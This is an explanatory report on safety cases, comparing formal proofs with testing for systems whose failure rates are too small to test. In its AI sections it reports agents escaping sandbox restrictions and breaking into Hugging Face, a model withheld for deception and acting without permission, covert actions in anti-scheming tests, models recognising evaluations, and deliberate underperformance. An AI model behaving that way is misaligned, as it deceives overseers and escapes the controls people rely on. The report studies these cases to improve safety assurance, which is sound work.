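# A priori formal arguments in safety cases for systems that cannot be tested

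## Safety cases, proofs and a priori justification

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Operators of nuclear plants, petrochemical installations and railways submit safety cases to a regulator to obtain a licence, and some developers of advanced AI now include them in their safety policies. Much of the evidence usually comes from tests and from experience with similar systems. For some systems, nobody can observe enough behaviour before someone has to decide whether to switch them on. A formal argument is attractive in these cases because a mathematician can prove that a design has some property without running anything. Engineers, computer scientists and philosophers disagree about how much confidence such a proof can justify in the real system.

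### What a safety case contains

Safety cases began in Britain, where the nuclear industry formally introduced them in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). Until then, companies mostly showed that a plant was safe by showing that they had followed the design rules. A run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s cast doubt on that approach, and critics complained that the rules gave companies little reason to examine the dangers of their own systems comprehensively (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, *Safety cases for frontier AI*, 2024). With a safety case, the reviewer treats the system as unsafe until the developer has argued convincingly that it is safe. Engineers use the wider term "assurance case" for a document of the same kind that may also cover security and other properties.

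Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into objectives, scope, arguments and evidence. The objective is the claim the developer has to establish, and it can be numerical. In their sketch for an AI system, the yearly probability of an event that kills a thousand people or more has to stay below one in ten million. The scope fixes the conditions under which the claim holds, such as who may use the system and for how long. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) ties the claim to a "deployment window", after which the developer has to make the case again. Feakins and colleagues find that too narrow. They point out that engineers in the older industries start the safety case with the design and keep it up to date until the system goes out of service.

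The argument in a safety case connects the evidence to the claim. In *Formalism in Safety Cases*, Rushby (2010) took a published example argument about a control system with three hazards and rewrote its top level in formal logic. In his version, the system is acceptably safe if the claim suits the system and its context and the system handles every hazard on the list of all relevant hazards. The developers rule out the first hazard by mathematically verifying the design. For the second, they trace back the combinations of faults that could cause it and estimate its probability at no more than one in a million per year. A theorem-proving program can check the whole argument in seconds. But the argument takes as an axiom that there are exactly three hazards, and the only support for that axiom is a document that human reviewers have read and approved. The program will therefore accept the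 argument even if a fourth hazard exists.

### Why the conclusion stays fallible

True premises guarantee the conclusion of a deductive argument, but only make the conclusion of an inductive argument probable or credible. Safety cases usually mix the two kinds, according to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025), which shows how easily one can be mistaken for the other. For example, a company might claim that it will take an AI system offline within seven days of detecting a new type of cyberattack. It supports this with time limits for monitoring incidents, revising the safety case and carrying out the emergency protocol. The limits add up to seven days, but the claim follows only with the further premise that staff carry out these activities one after another without delay, which a reviewer may well doubt.

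In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) want engineers to make every step of a safety case deductive if they can, so that doubts come into the open. They do not expect this to give certainty, because the premises are "reasonable or plausible" and the conclusion can be no more certain than they are. A defeater is a doubt or fact that would undermine a step of the case if it held. For example, the test report may concern an earlier version of the software, or the staff may ignore the emergency protocol under pressure. Developers can at most look hard for defeaters, answer those that have answers and openly accept the rest.

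Small doubts also add up. Barrett and colleagues worked through a fragment of a safety case with seven components, all of which had to hold. To reach 95% confidence in the fragment, they needed about 99.3% confidence in each component (0.993^7 ≈ 0.95, if the components are independent). A full safety case has far more than seven components. They say such confidence is very hard to justify, particularly for judgements about future events, but add that several independent lines of argument for the same claim might help.

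Kaas and Habli (2024), in *Assuring AI safety*, conclude that a good safety case gives fallible knowledge, which means that someone can know from it, in the ordinary sense, that a system is safe and still be wrong. They contrast this with formal argument, whose conclusion must be true if the premises are true and the inferences contain no mistakes. Both conditions matter a great deal when the conclusion is about a machine.

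### A priori and empirical justification

A belief has a priori justification when reasoning alone supports it. For example, anyone can establish that 17 is prime by thinking about it. But someone has to test a bus to establish that it can brake at 5 m/s². Philosophers call justification that depends on observation empirical, or a posteriori.

The distinction between a priori and empirical justification concerns where the support for a conclusion comes from, whereas deduction and induction differ in how strongly the support establishes the conclusion. A flawless deduction with one measured premise yields an empirical conclusion, which is only as trustworthy as the measurement. A mathematician who has checked a conjecture for a billion numbers without finding a proof has inductive support for it that comes entirely from calculation. Philosophers dispute whether a priori reasoning ever gives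 certainty, but the distinction does not depend on the answer. In a safety argument, the mathematics is a priori, and whatever connects it to a particular machine on a particular road is at least partly empirical.

### What a formal proof establishes

A formal proof is a derivation in a stated logic, written out so fully that a program can check every step. To apply formal methods, engineers describe a system and its surroundings mathematically in a system model (not to be confused with an "AI model", which is a trained neural network). They also write a specification, which states precisely what the system must or must not do. The proof then shows that the system model meets the specification, given certain premises, which are assumptions that the proof relies on but does not establish.

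Rushby gives the example of mechanisms that keep a system running when a component breaks. A proof can show that such a mechanism works if no more than a stated number of components fail, and only in stated ways. He writes that many of these systems fail in practice because their components break in ways the designers had not assumed. He still considers the proof useful because engineers have to write down exactly which failures they assume in order to carry it out. They can then estimate separately how likely the assumption is to hold.

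### The stopping-distance theorem

The same structure appears in a problem small enough to prove in a few lines. A vehicle is travelling along a straight road at speed v when an obstacle comes into view. The premises are these:

- The vehicle does not speed up before the brakes take hold.
- The brakes take hold after a reaction time of at most r.
- From then until the vehicle stands still, it decelerates at a rate of at least b.

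The specification is that the vehicle comes to rest within a certain distance. The theorem is that it does so within

v²/(2b) + vr.

The vehicle travels at most vr during the reaction time. Once it brakes at rate a, the square of its speed falls by 2a for every metre it travels. (If its current speed is u, then in a short time dt the speed changes by −a·dt and the vehicle covers u·dt, so u² changes by 2u times −a·dt, which is −2a times the distance covered.) Since a is never less than b, the square of the speed falls by at least 2b per metre. It starts at v² or less, so it reaches zero within v²/(2b) metres. The total stopping distance is therefore at most vr + v²/(2b).

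The vehicle needs at most 50 metres to stop from 20 m/s (72 km/h) if it reacts within half a second and brakes at 5 m/s² or more. It travels up to 10 metres while reacting and up to 40 while braking. An operator might therefore let it drive at that speed wherever its sensors can see 50 metres of clear road.

On a wet road, the vehicle can brake at only 4 m/s². The braking distance grows to 50 metres and the total to 60, so a vehicle that first detects an obstacle 50 metres ahead will hit it at about 9 m/s, or 32 km/h. The theorem is still true because it is a conditional statement, and it gives the correct answer for the wet road when b is set to 4. But the premise that the vehicle brakes at 5 m/s² or better is false there.

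The formula is a stripped-down form of a rule for real vehicles. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed a provable minimum distance between a car and the one in front, because nobody could drive enough test miles to demonstrate the accident rate they wanted. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, examined the rule closely. If the front car travels at speed w and can brake at a rate of at most B, and the rear car may accelerate at up to a during its reaction time, the minimum gap is

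vr + ar²/2 + (v + ar)²/(2b) − w²/(2B),

or zero if this comes out negative. With a stationary front car and no acceleration it reduces to the simple theorem. If the rear car accelerates at 3 m/s² while it reacts, the 50 metres of the dry road become almost 57. The premise that the vehicle does not speed up was therefore worth more than six metres, and the short formula contains no symbol for it.

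### Three separate questions

Someone who reads "the vehicle has been proved safe" can doubt it on three grounds, and each calls for different work.

**Is the theorem true?** A reader settles this by checking the steps of the reasoning. Pencil and paper are enough for the stopping-distance proof. Longer proofs are harder to check by eye, and Rushby reports that his theorem prover has repeatedly found flaws in arguments he had considered cast iron or obvious.

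Checking a proof cannot establish whether its premises hold for the real system. Koopman and colleagues list conditions that can reduce a car's braking below the assumed figure: worn tyres, overheated brakes, a splash from a puddle, a downhill slope, and a bend that uses up part of the tyres' grip. The premise has to hold for the road under each tyre throughout the manoeuvre, but a car can begin to brake on dry asphalt and then meet ice.

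The obvious remedy is to assume weaker braking, but this can greatly increase the following distance. For two cars both travelling at 25 m/s, Koopman and colleagues calculated a gap of about 40 metres when both have good grip, and 727 metres when the rear car is on ice and the front car has excellent grip. A vehicle that always kept the larger gap would satisfy its premise in nearly any weather, but other road users would not tolerate such a gap in summer.

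A correct proof with true premises can still establish the wrong property if the specification does not capture safety. Koopman and colleagues found such a flaw in the following-distance rule, which compares where the two cars come to rest. Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s. The front car brakes at its maximum of 4 m/s², and the rear car brakes at 8 m/s² after a half-second reaction time in which it does not accelerate. Even if the cars start bumper to bumper, the rear car's calculated resting place is 15 metres behind the front car's, so the rule gives a minimum gap of zero. But the rear car gains a metre on the front car before it starts to fall back, so they collide if the initial gap is less than a metre. Koopman and colleagues corrected the formula by requiring the rear car to stay behind at every moment.

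One could instead classify this fault under the first question. The theorem "the cars do not collide" is false for these two cars, while "the rear car comes to rest behind the front car" is true but does not guarantee safety. The distinction matters to a reviewer because a proof checker would catch the error only if someone had written "at every moment" into the specification.

Other choices in a specification involve a judgement about what counts as harm. A car boxed in by traffic cannot rule out a crash, so Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues aimed for a vehicle that never causes an accident and can make up for other drivers' reasonable mistakes, rather than one that is never in an accident. That may be the best target available, but someone has to decide that it is good enough. Kaas and Habli separate such value judgements, which people make when they set the requirements and the threshold for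 "safe enough", from the factual question of whether a system meets its requirements.

People who accept all three questions still disagree about what a proof is worth in a safety case. Some hold that confidence in a system has to come from observing it. Others think a proof can justify a safety claim, and some researchers have proposed using proofs to guarantee the safety of advanced AI. Critics answer that a proof applies only to a mathematical model, never to the physical system. A more modest view is that a proof raises the probability that a system is safe by an amount an assessor can try to estimate. Other researchers want to combine theory with experiments on how AI systems behave during training.

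## The view that confidence must come from observation

Engineers have learned most of what they know about how machines fail from actual failures. On the empirical view, an argument can organize this experience but cannot replace it. For example, the stopping-distance theorem is of no use until engineers measure the braking rate in a test drive.

Trials also expose faults that nobody thought to look for. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) reproduces data from an experiment in which Nagel and Skrivan removed bugs from programs one at a time and tracked how often the programs failed. One program failed on 98% of its inputs after the first correction and on fewer than one in a thousand after the sixth. Each failure led the researchers to the next fault, so they needed no theory of what was wrong with the program.

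AI developers make the same case for gradual exposure. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes giving some staff access to a model trained for very long tasks. The model failed in ways that pre-deployment tests had not captured. OpenAI withdrew access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. It concluded that releasing systems in steps is valuable because developers learn things at each step that they could not have learned from the previous one.

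### The Nimrod safety case and Leveson's criticism

The empirical view can also draw on an accident in which a safety case failed. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all fourteen people on board died. Its safety case had taken nearly four years to produce and had cost more than £400,000, according to the official review by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*. Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". In passages reproduced in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, he concludes that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss.

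His explanation was that the people involved had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* recounts that he called their work "archaeological" because they dug up old design documents to show that the Nimrod was safe, when they should have been looking for gaps.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks the format itself encourages this mistake. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2016), she warns of confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a conclusion one has already reached. Someone who has to write an argument that a system is safe will collect reasons why it is safe. The regulator may then adopt the same frame of mind, although its job is to be an adversary. When Andrew Rae made this last point in a 2014 thread on the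 System Safety Mailing List, Peter Ladkin replied that, if so, the engineers who check civil aircraft designs should be badly affected by the same bias, and asked why they aren't.

Defenders of safety cases concede part of the criticism. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some objections as based on false premises, such as the belief that companies only write the safety case at the end of development, but they consider the risk of confirmation bias credible. In *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, Hobbs (2015) writes that researchers have shown that it is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to produce a safety case free of this bias.

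The Nimrod is an awkward example for a pure empiricist, though, because the people who thought the aircraft was "safe anyway" were relying on an observation. It had flown successfully for 30 years, and they drew too much from that. So the accident supports the narrower lesson that somebody has to look for ways the system could fail, not a general rule of trusting observation and distrusting argument. This lesson applies to test results as much as to proofs, since developers choose which tests to run just as mathematicians choose which premises to assume.

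### How developers of frontier AI argue for safety

Safety cases for frontier AI models, the most capable ones, rest mostly on observation. Buhl and colleagues expected the first safety cases to argue that a model cannot cause a catastrophe because tests show it lacks certain dangerous abilities. Once a model has dangerous abilities, the developer has to argue instead that safeguards will hold or that the model will not use those abilities to cause catastrophic harm.

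OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, moves the argument to an earlier stage, training. It proposes that developers write structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for what it does. The company calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and doubts that it can make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complex behaviour that nobody has seen before. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only training, not the later use of the model inside and outside the company.

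The guidelines list three kinds of safeguard: training that avoids rewarding bad behaviour, containment in a sandbox (a closed computing environment), and live monitoring. The evidence for each comes from trying it. For containment, for example, the evidence comes from repeated attempts to break out.

One of the procedures is a direct answer to Leveson. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (Bu Shuqing, 2026) reports that a team member who did not write the safety case must write a dissent that looks for holes in it and gives a separate estimate of the risk, and the training team must reply. Senior leaders then review the case, and each of them can veto the run. The Nimrod team had no such opponent. A colleague in the same company may not be an effective opponent, though, since they may share the assumptions of the people who wrote the case.

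The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomed the guidelines but did not think following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He also worried about arguments that rely on listing risks. Rushby's three-hazard example has the same weakness.

By November 2026, OpenAI had put safety cases into use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review that a model has to pass before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before it goes to the public. The company also signed agreements with four outside assessors that month. One of them, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, will examine four claims, which Mowshowitz lists in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

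- Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its developers' intentions.
- Strong tests do not bring out subversion.
- The model has not attempted subversion while employees were using it.
- If the model did reason its way to subversion, someone could detect the reasoning.

The claims about tests and internal use are based on what people have seen so far. The last claim is harder to check by observation because it concerns reasoning that may never have occurred. Assessors can train a model to scheme and see whether the monitors catch it, but they then have to assume that a model that came to scheme by itself would reason just as visibly.

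### When the tolerated failure rate is too small

Suppose a system fails with the same unknown probability p on every trial, and that the trials do not influence one another. The chance that it gets through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. After n clean trials, an assessor can ask how large p could be before such a run of luck became implausible. If the assessor draws the line at a 5% chance, the limit is the value of p for which

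(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

After 3,000 trials without a failure, the assessor can claim with 95% confidence that the system fails less than about once in a thousand trials. If the system had failed once, the limit would be about 4.7/3,000, or 1.6 failures in a thousand trials.

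Testing is good enough for many systems. Engineers who want to show that an emergency shutdown system fails on at most one demand in 10,000 need about 30,000 clean tests, which is laborious but feasible. Testing is not enough for aircraft controls, which must be far more reliable. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, put the traditional requirement for life-critical systems at a failure probability of between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹ for a mission of one to ten hours.

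Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test a system against the strictest of these figures. A system that fails with a probability of 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour mission runs for ten billion hours on average before it fails. With one unit on test, the average wait for a failure is therefore about 1.14 million years. With ten units running side by side, it is about 114,000 years, and Butler and Finelli note that testers can rarely afford more. Even 10,000 units would take 114 years on average, and a single failure is too few to estimate the rate with any precision. By the 3/n rule, showing with 95% confidence that the system meets the figure requires three billion missions without a failure, or about 3.4 million years on one unit.

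Tests can run faster than real time by skipping the idle time between inputs. If engineers can test each input in a tenth of a second, the average wait for a failure falls to about 32 years for a system that receives one input an hour, and to 16 months for one that receives one input a day. But flight controls process ten or more inputs a second, so there is no idle time to skip.

Removing bugs does not help enough either, although Nagel and Skrivan's early results were impressive. Butler and Finelli fitted a curve to the falling failure rate and extended it. At ten inputs a second, the target of 10⁻⁹ per mission allows about three failures in 10¹⁵ inputs. To reach it, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs, and the last would take 340,000 years to appear, because failures become rarer as the program improves. For the other five programs in the experiment, the last bug would take between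 45,000 and 680,000 years.

Another idea is to have separate teams write several versions of the program and use the output that most versions agree on. Suppose two versions each fail on one input in 100,000. If they fail independently, both will fail on only one input in ten billion. But programmers on different teams can make the same mistake in a difficult part of the program, and showing by experiment that joint failures are that rare takes as many tests as showing that a single program is that reliable. Butler and Finelli concluded that neither experiments nor intuition can justify assuming independence at these levels.

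In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) found that if a system has run for t hours without failing, and the assessor knows nothing else about it, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is only about one half.

The calculation is short. Suppose the system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, and the assessor initially treats every value of λ as equally likely. The chance of a clean record over t hours is e^(−λt), so after seeing one, the assessor's probability density for λ is t·e^(−λt). The chance of a further s clean hours is the average of e^(−λs) over this density:

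∫₀^∞ t·e^(−λt)·e^(−λs) dλ = t/(t + s).

The chance that a system will run without failure for as long as it already has is one half. To be 99% sure of the next ten hours, the assessor needs a failure-free record of 990 hours. For a 10⁻⁹ chance of failure in those ten hours, the record must be ten billion hours long, which is again Butler and Finelli's figure.

An assessor who has good reason to expect a low failure rate can do better than this. Then part of the confidence comes from that prior reason, and the reason needs support of its own. (A proof that the software contains no faults is one candidate, discussed later in the report.)

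Buhl and colleagues sketched a yearly limit of one in ten million for the risk of an AI catastrophe. Showing by this method that a system meets the limit would take thirty million years without such an event. Running a million copies would not shorten the wait to thirty years, because the limit applies to the risk from all the copies together. The copies are also the same trained network and share its faults, so they do not provide a million independent trials.

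### When the first failure is irreversible

Some failures would be too harmful to risk in testing even if the tolerated rate were high. Suppose people would accept a 1% chance that a system causes an irreversible disaster each time they use it. By the 3/n rule, about 300 clean trials would demonstrate that the risk is no higher than this. But if the true probability is exactly 1%, there is a 95% chance that running 300 trials would cause the disaster. If the probability is much higher, testers would find out sooner, but only by causing the disaster. Running the trials is therefore acceptable only to someone who is already confident that the system would pass.

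Irreversible failures also prevent developers from improving a system by repairing it after each failure. Nagel and Skrivan could correct a program because they and the program were still there after it failed. OpenAI could withdraw its long-task model for the same reason. A developer can stop a training run and return to an earlier version of the model, but cannot recall a copy that has spread to other people's computers.

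Empiricists can fairly object that most systems have smaller failures before a catastrophe, such as a leak before an explosion or an unauthorised action before a disastrous one. An industry can learn from survivable accidents like these. For example, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI models that carry out tasks by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI responded by rebuilding its containment, and it now monitors its frontier models in most internal and external uses.

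The objection works if small failures come before the large one, someone notices them, and they have the same causes. For a pressure vessel, engineers can support these conditions with physics and with burst tests on other vessels. It is less clear that the conditions hold for an AI model that can plan. A model that misbehaves only when it predicts that it will succeed might give no warning through small failures, because those would lead people to correct it. Whether any AI model would behave this way is disputed. A record without small failures cannot settle the dispute, because we would expect the same record from a safe model and from one that is waiting until it can succeed.

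### When tests do not represent use

The 3/n rule assumes that the system faces the same conditions in the tests as it will in use. If the conditions change, even a long clean record loses much of its value. The Nimrod's 30-year record came in large part from younger aircraft doing less demanding work. In *PIPER 25*, a speech to an oil and gas safety conference published by the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, Haddon-Cave recalled that the air force had used the fleet much more intensively from the late 1990s, and that the ageing aircraft became harder to maintain while their retirement kept being postponed.

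OpenAI had the same problem with its long-task model. OpenAI writes that a test is most useful if it matches real deployment in the kind and length of task. A model that works for days has many more opportunities to do something unwanted than one that answers a question, so short tests provide little evidence about how it will behave. Developers can fix this kind of mismatch, at least in principle, by making the tests longer and more varied.

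A less familiar difficulty arises if the system can tell that it is being tested. A bridge carries a test load exactly as it carries traffic, but an AI model may be able to tell from the text it receives that the situation is artificial. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) directly measured how well AI models can tell tests from real use, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. Each model's score was the probability that it rated a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, and the human comparison group scored 0.92. Both humans and AI models did better on transcripts of an agent carrying out a task than on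 transcripts of a conversation.

These figures show that the models of 2025 could recognise many tests when asked, but not that a model considers whether it is being tested unprompted, or that it behaves differently when it does. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) addressed these questions more directly in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained two OpenAI models to reason from written rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking an instruction or hiding relevant information. Across 26 tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

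The measured rate of covert action fell thirtyfold, to 0.4%. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be a test, and the researchers found causal evidence that a model acts covertly less often when it believes this. They could not rule out that some of the improvement came from the models' awareness of the tests. The rate in real use may therefore be higher than 0.4%, and nobody can tell from the experiment how much higher.

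Suppose an AI model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, and it recognises 90% of them. Only about a hundred of a thousand clean tests then provide any information about its behaviour in use, and the upper limit on its failure rate rises from 0.3% to 3%. If it recognises every test, the tests put no upper limit on its failure rate. The assessor usually does not know what share of tests the model recognises.

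Tests of ability have a similar weakness. Anthropic's safety-case sketches (2024) concern a hypothetical model whose developers cannot rule out that it can deliberately underperform on capability tests. Buhl and colleagues expected developers to start with the argument from incapacity, but for such a model that argument is not enough by itself, because the results look alike whether the model cannot do a task or chooses not to show that it can.

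OpenAI addresses the problem in its September guidelines by asking developers to track whether a model recognises tests and to set thresholds above which they block a run, The Indian Express reports. This is sensible, but it works only if developers can detect the recognition. They can look for signs of it in the model's written reasoning, but they would miss a model that recognises a test without writing that down.

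### What empiricists can reply

One answer is gradual exposure, in which a developer begins with a few users and harmless tasks and widens access only as the clean record grows. Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a system with 1,000 clean hours a 10% chance (1,000/10,000) of reaching 10,000 clean hours, whether the developer gets there in one step or in fifty. Small steps reduce what is at stake when a failure comes and let somebody correct the fault before the next step, but they do not in themselves make a failure less likely. Gradual exposure therefore works well where early failures are visible and do little harm, and poorly where the first failure is irreversible or the model delays misbehaving until it has more access.

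Developers can also make a weaker claim. Even if nobody can show that an AI model will never try to do harm, it may be possible to show that the model cannot get out of its environment. OpenAI relies more on sandboxing and monitoring while a model is in training, when its behaviour is least certain, and gives the model no live internet access. This claim is easier to test, because engineers can attack a sandbox thousands of times with little risk, but it is still hard to satisfy. In September 2026, one of OpenAI's agents got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot, according to the *Wall Street Journal* report that Mowshowitz quotes. A weaker claim also limits how the system can be used. A model that never leaves its sandbox is of little use to the public, so the developer eventually has to claim more.

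Adversarial testing replaces random trials with a deliberate search for failures, and is perhaps the best reply to Leveson. A good attacker can find in a day a fault that random inputs would take centuries to hit. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet from inside the sandbox and contact agents they should be isolated from. It also turns failures from real use into new tests, and found that models which improved on these tests behaved more safely in use afterwards.

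A successful attack gives a clear result. For example, OpenAI cancelled the release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests showed that it was more deceptive than its predecessor and more inclined to go ahead without permission. If every attack fails, the result is much harder to interpret, because the attacks are not a random sample of what the system will meet and so the 3/n rule does not apply. The strength of the evidence then depends on how the attackers compare with whatever the system meets later. If the attackers are themselves AI models, the developer also has to trust that they performed as well as they could.

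None of these methods comes close to demonstrating a failure probability of 10⁻⁹. An empiricist can accept this and conclude that nobody should operate a system whose safety depends on such a number. That position is consistent, but few people have been willing to follow it. Airliners with computerised flight controls carry passengers every day, and regulators approved them based partly on design reviews and controls on how engineers write the software, since no flight test could have shown that they met the target.

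## The view that a proof can carry a safety claim

Tests cannot show that flight software meets its target because there are far too many situations to try. In the late 1960s, computer scientists including Tony Hoare and Edsger Dijkstra developed ways to reason about programs mathematically. This is possible because a program consists of exact instructions, and the reasoning can cover every input at once.

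*When Formal Systems Kill* (Abramson and Pike, 2011) quotes Dijkstra's remark that tests are good at revealing bugs but "hopelessly inadequate for showing their absence". For example, a function that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. A computer that tested a billion of them every second would need about 585 years to try them all.

Most other products need far fewer tests than software because physical things usually respond gradually to changes in conditions. If a bridge carries a heavy lorry, it will carry a lighter one. Engineers can also build a wing to withstand one and a half times the load they expect. Abramson and Pike point out that software has no equivalent of this safety margin, since changing a single bit can reverse what a program does. Paulson, in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, compares software to a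 car that drives well but might explode if exactly 26 leaves blow underneath it, a fault that no ordinary test drive would find.

Abramson and Pike claim that verification can give absolute certainty that a computer system is safe, but only relative to its specification and to assumptions about its surroundings.

### Proving a short program

The following program divides a whole number a by a whole number b. It subtracts b repeatedly, counts the subtractions in q and keeps what is left in r.

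```
q := 0
r := a
while r ≥ b:
    r := r − b
    q := q + 1
```

A precondition states what must be true before the program starts. Here it is that a ≥ 0 and b > 0. A postcondition states what must be true when the program finishes, which here is that

a = q·b + r and 0 ≤ r < b.

The difficulty is the loop, which may run any number of times. Hoare's method is to find an invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and stays true after every pass. For this program, the invariant is that a = q·b + r and r ≥ 0. The proof has four steps:

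- Before the loop, q is 0 and r is a, so the invariant says that a = 0·b + a and a ≥ 0. Both are true.
- Each pass replaces r with r − b and q with q + 1. Since (q + 1)·b + (r − b) = q·b + r, the equation still holds. The program only enters the loop if r ≥ b, so r − b is not negative.
- The loop stops when r < b. Together with the invariant, this gives the postcondition.
- The loop does stop, because r falls by at least 1 on every pass and never goes below zero.

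Suppose the programmer types r > b instead of r ≥ b. The program then divides 12 by 4 and returns 2 with remainder 4. If b is a million, it gives a wrong answer only when a is a positive multiple of a million. A tester who picks a at random from a wide range would need about three million tests for a 95% chance of seeing the fault. The proof fails immediately because the loop now stops when r ≤ b, which does not imply r < b.

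The correct program still depends on its precondition. If b is 0, the program keeps subtracting 0 and never stops. The postcondition also contains no time limit. Dividing two billion by one takes two billion passes, so a correct answer may come too late for an aircraft's controls.

Together, a precondition and a postcondition form a function contract. Software tools can do much of the checking. Using a method of Dijkstra's, a tool works backwards through the program from the postcondition, calculating what must be true before each instruction. A theorem prover then tries to show that the precondition implies the condition calculated for the start of the program. A person usually has to supply the loop invariants.

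Another technique, abstract interpretation, needs no contracts. The tool tracks a range for each variable instead of its exact value. If x lies between 0 and 10, then x + 1 lies between 1 and 11, so the program can safely divide by x + 1. The ranges can also cause false alarms. If the tool's range for x is −5 to 5, it will warn about dividing by x, even if the program never sets x to zero.

### Evidence for one claim, or a check on the whole argument

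Developers can use formal methods in an assurance case in two ways. They can offer a proof as evidence for one claim, such as "this function never divides by zero", and support the other claims with tests, analysis or expert judgement. They can also write the assurance case's argument itself in logic and have a program check that the conclusion follows.

In his three-hazard example, Rushby cited a proof as evidence about the first hazard and wrote the top-level argument in logic. The theorem prover can also list every document the conclusion depends on, such as the hazard analysis.

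Rushby formalises the argument because real safety cases are very large. He doubts that a reviewer would reliably notice if a sound one were changed slightly so that it no longer worked. If a program checked the logic, experts could spend their time on the evidence and the assumptions. Engineers could also remove an assumption to see whether the conclusion still follows, or generate software that monitors an assumption while the system runs.

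Graydon, in *Formal Assurance Arguments*, objected that nobody had shown that formalising safety arguments helps. He surveyed twenty papers that proposed formalising these or similar arguments and found no substantial evidence of a benefit in any of them. Only one tried to show that the problem formalisation was meant to solve existed, citing an earlier review that had found 45 instances of faulty reasoning in three safety arguments. Graydon found that none of the review's seven kinds of error was strictly a matter of logical form. The most common was giving reasons that do not suit the claim, with 16 instances, followed by ambiguous language, with ten.

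Graydon uses an argument about an imaginary Desert Bank to show why a checker misses such errors. The Desert Bank is a bank, and banks are next to rivers, so the program derives that the Desert Bank is next to a river. Each step is valid, but the word "bank" changes meaning. Formalisation could also make the system less safe. Managers, mechanical engineers and safety assessors need to read the argument, but many of them cannot read formal logic and may make mistakes if they misunderstand it.

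The best reply is that formalisation forces people to write down steps that prose lets them skip. One of Graydon's own examples is the inference that a program meets its deadlines because reviewers have read the code and it has passed its unit tests. This might sound reasonable in a long report, but in logic somebody has to write it as a rule, and a reviewer who sees the rule by itself may notice that neither reading code nor passing unit tests establishes how fast the program runs. Graydon replies that a person still has to notice the error, and that reviewers cannot judge a premise without seeing how the argument uses it.

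Neither side knows how often human reviewers miss purely logical errors, and three safety arguments are a small sample. Graydon proposed experiments in which volunteers review arguments with and without automatic checks. Rushby had also called for experiments, and Graydon credits him as the only author in the survey to admit that the benefit was a hypothesis.

Newer tools reduce the work of formalisation. *Assuring Transformative Technologies* (Bloomfield, 2024) describes software that turns an assurance case into a logic program, using a language model to translate the claims. Bloomfield puts the translation's accuracy at about 96%. At that rate, a case with 500 claims would contain about 20 faulty translations, and a logic checker could accept all of them because it does not compare them with the original sentences. Bloomfield also applied the method to a demonstration shutdown system for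 a nuclear reactor. This raised several doubts, for example about the specification of handwritten code, but it was not the controlled comparison Graydon had asked for.

### What aviation regulators let a proof replace

Proofs about code have been used in practice for much longer than formalised safety arguments. Makers of civil aircraft follow the software standard DO-178, under which they must verify a program against high-level requirements for its overall behaviour and low-level requirements for its individual parts. The 1992 edition relied mainly on tests to do this. The 2011 edition has a supplement on formal methods, DO-333, which lets developers replace some of the tests with proofs.

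Tests under DO-178 also have to exercise the program's structure. If some of the code never runs in any test, then a test is missing, a requirement is missing or the code has no purpose. A proof does not run the code at all, so developers need another way to find these gaps. According to Moy and Ledinot (2013), in *Testing or Formal Verification*, DO-333 asks them to establish four things instead:

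- Every requirement has a proof, and the developers have justified every assumption the proof makes.
- The requirements fix the correct output for every input condition.
- No output depends on an input that it should not depend on.
- The program contains no code that serves no requirement.

People have to check the last point by review or some other non-formal analysis. Moy and Ledinot add that formal methods cannot detect every missing requirement.

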